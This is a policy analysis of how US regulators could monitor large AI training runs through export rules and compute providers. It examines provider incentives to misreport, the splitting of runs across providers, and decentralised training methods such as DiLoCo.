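Holland & Knight expects a significant compliance burden along the whole supply chain, from chip designers to cloud companies. Katten suggests that operators use their contracts to ban resale to listed companies, reserve the right to audit customers, and track how much computing each group of related customers receives. It also advises lenders to check compliance before financing data centres.

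How much of this is necessary depends partly on whether BIS applies the threshold to each listed company or to all of them together, which is unclear. In a data centre with 20,000 H100s and 5,000 customers, at most 26 customers could cross a per-company threshold at any one time, so the operator could focus on those after checking whether smaller accounts have the same owner. If all listed companies count together, any of the 5,000 customers might add to the total, and the operator would have to check who owns nearly all of them.

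BIS could reduce the burden considerably by choosing the first reading. But several small customers may really be one company, so even a limit per company requires some checks on ownership.

The rule also requires data centres to disclose customer information to their suppliers. An operator that buys from five sellers may have to provide much the same information five times. Some sellers may run their own cloud businesses or invest in the operator's rivals, so the operator could reasonably worry about showing them its customer list. A standard certificate from an independent auditor would reduce the duplication and give BIS better evidence than the operator's word. The rule's approach would be cheaper if Nvidia sold every chip directly, but many chips reach data centres inside servers that other companies assemble and resell.

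#### Nvidia's response

Nvidia had started to restrict its customers before the rule came out. Earlier in November it told data centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. It also required its official partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, which relays a CNBC report. The headline links Nvidia's legal warning to the new rule, but the text shows the warning concerned the Remote Access Security Act.

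The 51 per cent condition closely matches the 50 per cent test that BIS reads into the 2023 rule, but meeting it doesn't ensure compliance with the new rule. An operator with 100,000 H100s could satisfy Nvidia's condition while renting 40,000 of them to a Chinese company, yet it would need a licence for about 39,000 of those. Nvidia will have to ask its customers how many chips they rent to Chinese companies, as well as what share.

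Such a condition can still be powerful, because Nvidia can withdraw a partner's status without going to court, and few government agencies can act as quickly. But Nvidia earns money from every chip that an operator buys to serve Chinese tenants, so its interests don't reliably match those of BIS.

#### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-documented enforcement case predates the rule. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports the government's timeline of the case against Megaspeed, the data centre company in Singapore. In 2024, Commerce Department officials looking for diverted chips noticed suspicious activity. They asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, then visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. By June 2025 Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and the Justice Department took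 over a criminal investigation into alleged smuggling that was still open in November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

In that case, officials used several of the tools the new rule depends on. Nvidia had records that helped investigators, and it could cut off the customer long before any trial. But officials had to suspect something before they asked Nvidia for help. The new rule would require Nvidia to collect information about a data centre's tenants before every shipment, so the records should already exist when investigators want them.

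The investigation also helps explain the rule's timing. The rule came out a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive. The resignation increased concern about Chinese companies renting Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

### A licence to supply and a duty to report

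The November rule requires a licence for a fairly small amount of computing and a limited set of customers, so these transactions can't go ahead until the government approves them. The proposals for frontier AI covered very large training runs and mostly used reporting requirements, which inform the government about a transaction without stopping it.

The January 2024 draft rule for cloud companies is the closest comparison. The comparison below assumes that the large models have abilities useful for hacking, as that draft required, and that American companies run all the data centres.

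| Customer and use | Report on training under the 2024 draft? | Licence under the 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan for a small model | No | Yes |
| A Chinese company trains a frontier model in Virginia | Yes | No |
| A British company trains a frontier model in Japan | Yes | No |
| An American company trains a frontier model in Virginia | No | No |

The two rules hardly overlap. The new one applies whether the customer trains models, runs them or leaves the chips idle, because the threshold depends on the computing power the customer can use. This makes the rule easier to enforce. A supplier needs to know who owns the customer and how many chips the customer can use, but nobody has to estimate utilisation or decide what counts as a training run.

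In return, BIS learns less about AI development. A licence application may describe what a customer intends to do, but BIS gets no record of what the customer does afterwards unless the licence requires reports. It also hears only from companies that want a licence. If BIS refuses most applications, Chinese customers will stop asking, and some may move to providers that don't use American chips, leaving BIS with less information about their work.

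Egan and Heim preferred supervised rentals partly for this reason. Case-by-case review lets BIS approve a large rental on condition that the operator reports the customer's chip-hours every month and cuts off the customer's access on request. A licence with those conditions would resemble their scheme, but would cover much smaller customers.

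## Developers that own their data centres or are tied to their provider

Customer checks are designed for cases where one company runs the chips and another uses them. Google, Meta and SpaceX do both. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips, but many of their providers own shares in them or earn a large part of their revenue from them. A regulator can require reports from all these companies, but it has less reason to believe those reports than reports from a provider with nothing at stake.

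### Who owns and runs the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five leading American developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, used about half of that capacity, nearly all of it on chips owned by their respective corporate groups. OpenAI and Anthropic used the rest.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names the main providers. The table below follows Epoch AI on who owns the chips that American developers use. The operators are inferred, because Epoch AI tracks owners and users, not operators.

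| Developer | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | One firm |
| Meta | Mostly Meta, with some rented from Google, CoreWeave and others | Mostly Meta | Mostly one firm |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Mostly SpaceX, some jointly with investors | SpaceX | One firm |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | The same companies | A shareholder and two suppliers with much at stake |
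| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX, CoreWeave | The same companies | Two shareholders, a rival developer and a neocloud |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance | Probably mostly the developers | Probably mostly the developers | Mostly one firm |

The evidence on Chinese companies is more limited. According to a news report in the dataset that Cen and colleagues compiled, ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the US government allowed the sale. This suggests that ByteDance buys its own hardware, but it doesn't show where the company trains its models.

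Anthropic is moving towards running its own machines. Its S-1, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, includes plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, will own and pay for some new US sites that Anthropic will rent (Dina (2026), *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). Anthropic also has five-year equipment leases for Google's TPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If Anthropic installs leased chips in a rented building and runs them itself, the investors are landlords, and no cloud company is involved that could report on Anthropic.

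SpaceX has started renting out clusters it built for itself. In June 2026 it was charging Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for its Colossus 1 site (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The Russian technology site iXBT reports that Colossus 2 will also serve Anthropic (*Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic*, 2026). A single cluster can therefore run its owner's work and a competitor's at the same time, and a regulator would have to ask SpaceX which chips were being used for each.

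### What a provider gains from a false report

Under the earlier assumptions about rents and margins, a training run of 10²⁶ operations might earn an independent provider about $41 million in profit. Suppose the developer gains $1 billion by hiding the run. If an inspection is certain to take place but detects only half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than twice the provider's gain to deter a breach.

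| Relationship | Provider's gain | Penalty needed | Outside record most likely to expose a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and developer are one firm | $1 billion | Over $2 billion | Internal job logs, seen by an inspector or leaked by staff |
| Provider owns 20% of the developer | $241 million | Over $482 million | The developer's invoices, or reports from its other providers |
| Provider is independent | $41 million | Over $82 million | The same, with less reason for either company to lie |

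The $1 billion figure is hypothetical, but the ranking doesn't depend on it, because a shareholder gets only a portion of the developer's gains while a parent company gets all of them.

An integrated firm can also hide a training run more easily than a separate developer and provider, who would both have to agree to lie. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A run on 38,000 chips would occupy about 1 per cent of them. Google could declare every chip truthfully but claim that this 1 per cent was working on search or advertising, and counting the chips would not expose the false claim.

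Most of the large rental arrangements fall in or near the middle row. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and in 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Cen and colleagues found public documents linking Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months they covered, and linking Anthropic and Google in 44 of them.

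A provider can have just as strong a motive not to report a developer without owning any shares in it. CoreWeave took in about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 45 per cent of it from one customer and 20 per cent from another. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI respectively. At 20 per cent, OpenAI was paying about $400 million a quarter. CoreWeave would therefore risk far more than the profit on one run if it reported something that OpenAI wanted hidden.

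A dependent provider also risks more if its customer can leave easily. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, and up to $120.5 billion in total, according to S-1 passages in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But iXBT reports that the firm commitments end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Other contracts are much harder to leave. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and would owe about 80 per cent of it even if it didn't use the machines. A provider with such a contract can report honestly and still get paid, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

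SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. If a regulator shut down Anthropic's training, SpaceX would lose a very large customer, but its own models would face less competition. A rival is therefore less likely than a shareholder to cover for a developer, and more likely to exaggerate the developer's violations. A regulator would need to check a rival's reports for false accusations as well as omissions.

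Fully independent providers are hard to find among the largest deals. Google comes close in its six-year, $10 billion contract with Meta. At roughly $1.6 billion a year, the contract is too small for either company to depend on, though the two compete in advertising and AI.

### Chip sellers that invest in their customers

Chip-sale records are supposed to catch a provider that hides hardware. They are weaker evidence when the seller has a stake in the provider.

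Nvidia has invested in Lambda, a neocloud that buys its chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent $35 billion of computing from Lambda at a site in Nueces County, Texas, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia would also hold the lease on the data centre. Nvidia would then be the chip seller, the tenant of the building and a part-owner of the cloud company, so a regulator comparing those three sets of records would not be comparing independent sources. The site's developer, Hut 8, and the local power company would also have records, but neither would normally know which chips had arrived.

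Nvidia has invested in xAI, whose first Colossus cluster ran on 100,000 Nvidia chips, so it profits from xAI's growth both as a supplier and as an investor. Nvidia would take a big risk by falsifying its sales figures, because its investors also rely on them. The more realistic danger is that it doesn't look closely at xAI.

Outsiders can't always tell how large these stakes are. In February 2026, news reports put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at both "up to $100 billion" and roughly $20 billion. Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships in their dataset by hand and confirmed every detail of 45, but the dataset doesn't include private deals. A regulator could easily get better information by requiring each provider to declare its stakes in customers, its suppliers' stakes in it, and any customer that brings in more than a tenth of its revenue. Listed companies already publish much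 of this, but often without naming the customer, so Epoch AI had to infer who CoreWeave's customers were.

### Checking in-house computing from outside

Epoch AI's estimates give some idea of what an outsider can learn without a developer's cooperation. For each developer, Epoch AI publishes a range that it considers 90 per cent likely to contain the true figure.

| Developer | Estimated use at the end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Top of range divided by bottom |
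|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 551,000 to 700,000 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.25 million to 2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 842,000 to 1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01 million to 2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Meta | 606,000 to 1.64 million | 2.7 |

SpaceX owns its chips, yet estimates of its computing have the narrowest range. At the end of 2025 most of its capacity was in a few well-known sites, whereas Google and Meta use the same kinds of chips for AI development as for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share of Google's computing could be between a third and two-thirds. The difference between the low and high estimates for DeepMind is large enough to cover 40 training runs of 38,000 chips each. A developer with a dedicated cluster is therefore easier to monitor from outside than one inside a conglomerate.

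Bills for rented compute provide a second record of how much a developer uses. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute both from the electrical capacity the company had disclosed and from its reported cloud spending. The two estimates were within about 6 per cent of each other for the end of 2025, but the spending-based estimate was about a third higher for the end of 2024. The methods disagreed much more for Anthropic, which had about 75 per cent of OpenAI's power capacity but only 42 per cent of its cloud spending. Cheaper chips, late growth or an error in the power figure, which came from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, could explain the gap.

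Anthropic's S-1 has since provided an official record of its spending. Tom's Hardware reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about a million H100s for six months, not far from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million for the end of 2025. But the filing doesn't include Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts or a breakdown by type of chip, and the public version redacts its total future commitments. OpenAI has filed only confidentially. For DeepMind, the nearest equivalent is the line "Alphabet-level activities" in Alphabet's accounts, which came to $16.76 billion in 2025 and includes legal costs and philanthropy.

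#### Chips, power and satellite images

Researchers already use chip sales, planning documents and satellite images to estimate how much hardware a company has. US export officials used Nvidia's sales records in the Megaspeed case. Sales records are less useful for Google, because its own TPUs provide about three-quarters of its computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. They can also be out of date or point to the wrong company. Epoch AI notes that a chip maker may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, and that the chips may not be in use until weeks or months later.

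Power and planning records have helped to find sites. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) mapped Anthropic's computing commitments to estimate that its emissions could reach 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. The group also counted plans for 177 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that would supply data centres directly. A site with its own power plant may hardly appear in a utility's records, but the plant is hard to hide and usually needs permits. In 2026 xAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator on a timetable for removing its temporary gas turbines.

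None of this shows what a company is doing inside a known site. By Epoch AI's figures, 38,000 H100s need about 55 megawatts. They would be conspicuous in a building of their own, but at Google's site in Oklahoma they would account for only about 6 per cent of the power.

#### Inspectors, employees and auditors

Finding a training run hidden among other work requires access to the company's internal records. Inspectors could compare records from the software that assigns jobs to chips with the company's report, and interview its engineers. American officials have visited data centres in export cases, but the US government doesn't appear to have ever carried out a routine inspection of one to check reports of training runs.

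Employees may be a better source, since a large training run involves many people. California's SB 53 protects some staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law. It wouldn't clearly protect an engineer who revealed only that a company had understated its computing use, and it doesn't cover a technician at a cloud company that develops no frontier models. A law that required reports of computing use would need its own protections for both.

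In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. Evaluators with access to code and test results could learn things that no cloud provider sees. But Anthropic is accepting them voluntarily, and evaluators who study models may never look at the computing records. A regulator would want an auditor whom the company can't choose or dismiss, and who must check that the company's chips, computing jobs and reported training runs match.

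#### Separating cloud and AI businesses

Where a developer has no independent provider, a government could also try to create one. The mildest version would require Google's cloud division to treat DeepMind as a customer, with an account, a contract and itemised bills. This would give an auditor records to check, and it fits the scheme of Heim and colleagues, which covers in-house computing. It wouldn't change the incentives, because the same shareholders would still own both divisions.

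Forcing Google to sell either DeepMind or its cloud business would change the incentives, but it would be expensive. Epoch AI suggests that DeepMind may pay less than half as much for computing as it would to rent Nvidia chips, partly because it doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. An independent DeepMind would also be a very large customer of Google, much as OpenAI is of CoreWeave, so Google might still be reluctant to report it. No government appears to have ordered such a separation for AI. Internal accounts checked by an outside auditor look like the better first step.

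### The conflict with competition policy

A regulator that enforces reporting rules through compute providers benefits from having few providers, while a competition authority usually wants more. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity or rights to revenue, along with some influence over the developers. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. Staff warned that such deals could make it costlier for developers to switch provider and give cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack.

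The FTC's concerns partly match those of an AI regulator. Looser financial ties between providers and developers would make providers more independent, which would help both competition policy and the enforcement of AI rules. A cloud provider that knows a developer's plans can tell a regulator more than one that only counts chip-hours, but the FTC's staff saw the same knowledge as a possible unfair advantage. A rule could reduce this problem by having providers report what they already hold for billing, without entitling them to ask a competitor for more.

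Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a separate inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of UK spending on rented infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. It attributed the low switching rate partly to technical barriers and to fees for moving data out. Easier switching would help most customers, but it would also help a developer leave a provider that checks carefully for one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to make the same checks.

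The CMA's finding may not apply to frontier developers, however. It covered ordinary businesses, which can find it hard to move their software. Anthropic has spread its work across at least four providers, and OpenAI across three.

#### Do reporting duties keep new firms out?

In reply to such concerns, Heim and colleagues say their scheme would apply only to very large providers and customers. The numbers mostly support them. If compliance costs each firm $5 million a year and chips rent for $2 an hour, as in the earlier example, a provider with 100,000 chips would spend 0.3 per cent of its revenue on compliance. The share rises to 0.75 per cent with 38,000 chips and to 5.7 per cent with 5,000, which could matter a good deal to a small neocloud.

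A high threshold doesn't exempt every new firm. Nscale, Fluidstack and Lambda have signed contracts with Anthropic worth $45 billion, $50 billion and $35 billion respectively. All three are much smaller than Amazon or Google, and a rule for very large clusters would probably cover them once their sites are running. But $5 million a year is trivial compared with contracts of that size. The cost of chips, buildings and power keeps most companies out of this business. Cen and colleagues found that ties in the AI industry were becoming more concentrated even though the United States had no lasting reporting duty for cloud companies.

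Waiting for permission would cost entrants far more than filing reports. A cluster of 100,000 chips earns $4.8 million a day at the same rent, so one day's delay costs about as much as a year of compliance. A provider that had to wait 90 days for a licence before serving a large customer would lose $432 million. Amazon could put the customer on machines it had already cleared, while a new company with one site and large debts might not survive the wait. Heim and colleagues' reply is therefore convincing for reports that a provider files while the work goes ahead, but much weaker for licences, unless the regulator has to decide within days or lets the provider start while it waits.

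## Splitting work across providers and training without one large cluster

An independent compute provider has less reason to hide a training run than a developer's parent company does, but it sees only the work done on its own chips. Anthropic uses at least four providers and OpenAI uses three, both for ordinary commercial reasons, so no single provider could report either developer's total compute use. A developer that wanted to avoid a report could also divide one training run among providers so that each provider's share stayed below the reporting threshold, much as some bank customers split deposits to avoid reports.

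Splitting a training run across providers has so far been difficult because training has needed one large, tightly connected cluster. New training methods reduce that need, and if they improve enough, developers might not have to get their chips from large providers.

### The ten-provider argument

Suppose a run takes C operations and each provider must report any customer that reaches a threshold of T. If a developer divides the run equally among n providers, none of them has anything to report only if

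C ÷ n < T, or n > C ÷ T

Heim and colleagues use this relationship to argue that a well-chosen threshold discourages splitting. They expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold T is just above what current models need, the next generation will need about 10T, and a developer would have to split the work among more than ten providers. At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that means eleven providers with about 35,000 H100s each for 90 days. Few companies can supply that many, and the developer would have to approach most of them without raising suspicion.

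The argument assumes that nobody has much reason to train a model between T and 10T. That was plausible in 2023, when the United States set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, because no existing model had reached it. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers now have good reasons to train models throughout this range, and training is much easier to split for the smaller ones.

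| Size of the run (operations) | Providers needed if T is 10²⁵ | If T is 10²⁶ | If T is 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 51 | 6 | 2 |
| 10²⁷ | 101 | 11 | 4 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 501 | 51 | 17 |

At a threshold of 10²⁶, a run the size of Grok 4's would need to be split across only six providers. The argument still holds for the largest runs, and it gets stronger as they grow. It is weak for a developer a generation behind the leaders, whose model could still be as capable as the one that worried the regulator when it set the threshold.

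The table also shows a drawback of raising the threshold to keep up with the frontier. Tripling it to 3 × 10²⁶ would spare some developers a report, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ could then go unreported if it were split between just two providers.

### Reporting the rate of use

A developer could also train part of the model at each provider in turn, which wouldn't require separate clusters to work together. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has computed in total.

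Compare two ways of dividing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations among six providers over 90 days, again at 34 per cent utilisation.

| | H100s at each provider | Time at each provider | Total each provider sees | Peak rate each provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 192,000 | 15 days | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ per second |
| All at once | 32,000 | 90 days | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ per second |

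The total is below 10²⁶ operations in both cases. But in the first, the rate is almost twice the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, so a rule that limits the rate would cover it. In the second, a provider sees a customer with 32,000 chips, a large number but fewer than a quick run of 10²⁶ operations would need.

A limit on the rate therefore helps most against the technically easier kind of splitting. To stay below both limits, a developer would have to slow the run down or get several clusters to train one model together.

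### Combining providers' records

A regulator could combine all providers' records instead of relying on any one provider's. Combining records is fairly easy within one company. Heim and colleagues note that a provider already has a consolidated view of its own data centres, and it could also combine accounts that have the same ultimate owner.

Combining records across companies is harder, and it is unclear who would do it. If providers exchanged records directly, Amazon would learn who Microsoft's biggest customers were and how much they bought. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from sharing that kind of information. Heim and colleagues recognise the antitrust risk and suggest a privacy-protecting technical system. It might tell participants only that an owner's combined use had crossed the threshold.

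It would be simpler for each provider to report its customers' compute use to the regulator, which would add up the totals. Rival providers would then learn nothing about one another. But the regulator would need reports on customers well below the main threshold, because a customer that splits its work can stay below that threshold at every provider. If providers reported every customer that reached 10²⁵ operations, a customer would have to split a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations across at least 51 providers to avoid being reported. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $16 million, so the reports would still concern large customers, although many of them would never have trained a frontier model.

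The loss of privacy seems modest, at least for domestic customers, if these reports contain only a company's name, registration number, ultimate owner and chip-hours.

Combined totals are most useful for finding developers that the regulator doesn't know about. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about two days, so its total would always be over the threshold, and the regulator couldn't learn anything from it about a particular run. But a combined total of 5 × 10²⁶ would be a very good reason to contact a company nobody had heard of.

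The method fails if providers can't tell that several customers have the same owner. A developer could use companies that look unrelated on paper, or pay other firms to rent the chips. Providers would need to agree on how to identify owners, and to check their largest customers closely enough to find out who was paying.

#### Resellers and marketplaces

If a reseller buys capacity from three cloud providers and splits one customer's work among them, each provider sees only the reseller. A provider may also mistake a reseller with a thousand small customers for a frontier developer.

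The reseller can correct both mistakes because it knows which customer used which chips. Identity checks like those in the January 2024 draft rule would not be enough. The reseller would also have to report each customer's total across all its suppliers, or adding an intermediary would defeat the purpose of combining records.

Chip-rental marketplaces create a similar problem with many more owners. A marketplace lists chips that belong to other people and lets a customer rent from several owners at once. An owner with 400 chips may know nothing about the customer except that it pays. If the marketplace handles bookings and payments, it can add up the customer's use, so it is the sensible party to hold the duty. If it only introduces customers to owners, there may be no one with a complete record.

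Until recently, a regulator could largely ignore small groups of chips, because a hundred scattered groups of 400 chips could not train a large model as efficiently as one cluster of 40,000.

### Why training has needed one cluster

Developers usually train large models in small steps. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and, at each step, uses a different portion of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their results to keep the copies identical, so none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update one another several times a second.

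Each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over an ordinary home connection, which can upload about 60 million bits a second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights. If each is a 32-bit number and the data has to go both out and back, one exchange takes

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds

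or about eight days. The model's training took roughly 235,000 such steps, so the exchanges alone would last about 5,000 years.

The links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second and respond within microseconds (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, in *Agora*). Even there, the constant coordination between servers is easily disrupted. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s.

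#### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, lets separate sites work alone for longer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point and sends that difference.
4. A program averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared model.
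5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

If the sites exchange results every 500 steps instead of every step, the traffic falls by a factor of 500. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's inventors managed this with only a small loss in the model's performance. In the DeepSeek example, the exchanges would still take ten years, so developers combine DiLoCo with compression. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones would cut that to a little over one year. Developers can also send the data in the background while the chips keep training.

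*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compresses the differences much further. From every 4,096 values, each participant sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Each participant saves what it left out and adds it to later rounds, so it eventually sends most of the information.

These methods have a price, since the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI finds that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, n sites need

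1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much computing as one site, which comes to about six times for 10,000 sites. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and the true loss at that scale could be larger or smaller.

The loss strengthens the ten-provider argument. If splitting caused no loss, six providers would be enough to hide a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With the loss, six separate clusters would have to perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, which would put each cluster's share over the threshold. The developer would need eight providers and 50% more computing, and the extra computing would cost about $410 million at $2 per chip-hour. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, the number of providers rises from 11 to 18. Hardly anyone would pay that much to avoid filing a report, though a developer might if it expected the government to forbid the run.

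### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models on chips that belong to different owners and communicate over the internet. The operation counts below use the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Hardware | Grok 4's computing as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
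| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | About 8,000 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not stated | About 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 participants at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | About 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | About 19,000 |

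Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind in both computing and model size. The computing claim is a close call, because Epoch AI had put the top of the range for earlier projects at 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Communication took up little of Covenant-72B's training time. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model less than a seventh of the size, was 82 per cent. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained over 40 days, was harder to train because most of its machines were too small to hold the whole model. Each held one slice, so data had to pass from machine to machine. The run processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a central H100 cluster would have, and it continued despite 607 departures.

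The models are well behind the frontier. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model of almost the same size trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' data and training methods differed. Better training text could account for much of the apparent gain in efficiency, so the comparison doesn't rule out a loss of quality from training over the internet.

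Covenant-72B also needed only 136 chips, eight B200s from each of seventeen participants. That is less than half the number a Chinese company can rent abroad under the 2026 remote-access rule without anyone needing a licence. One small neocloud could have done the same work in a single building. The run is good evidence that the method works with a model of this size, but weak evidence that hundreds of owners could together match a frontier cluster.

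#### How fast the gap might close

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in decentralised training runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the organisers would have to obtain an enormous number of chips.

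Folding@home, in which volunteers pooled their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, which also pools computers, has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same amount would pay for an AI site able to carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. People joined the Bitcoin network to earn money, which suggests that a large AI network would also have to pay its participants.

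For a regulator with a fixed threshold, a training run's distance from that threshold matters more than its distance from the frontier. Covenant-72B's training run would have needed about 210 times as much compute to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the compute used in such runs grows twentyfold a year, they would reach that level in less than two years and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about a year.

The newest runs give some reason to expect slower progress. Covenant-72B, which finished in early 2026, used about as much computing as the largest projects of 2025, and Pluralis-8B, which followed in July, was much smaller. Organisers may be testing methods before they attempt a bigger run, or they may be struggling to recruit hardware owners.

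### One company with many sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two developments that people often confuse. They use "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for training on chips that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. The same algorithms help both, but the two kinds of training have very different effects on regulation.

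Hyperscalers already train across sites. Google did so for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to Kryś and colleagues, though neither has published the distances. They do this mainly because it can be easier to find 500 megawatts of electricity in each of ten places than five gigawatts in one. They also do it for reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, simulates a system of 2.4 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year. In the simulation, ordinary training does useful work only 40 per cent of the time, even when the system can continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that don't wait for one another raises this to 86 per cent.

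The same team used the method on real hardware to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

A company that builds its own cables can train a model across distant sites without DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would together draw 10 gigawatts and exchange results over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Epoch AI estimates that spreading out the run would lengthen training by at most 5 per cent and add less than 1 per cent to construction costs. It still expects companies to first build single sites as large as they can, because one site is simpler to run.

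Training across many sites would still leave an intermediary to regulate. One company would own or rent all 23 sites, assign the work and pay the bills. Each site would need at least 300 megawatts, several times the power needed for a quick training run of 10²⁶ operations. A regulator could supervise the company much as before, provided the rule counted the sites together. The 2026 remote-access rule does this for linked data centres, but Executive Order 14110 did not.

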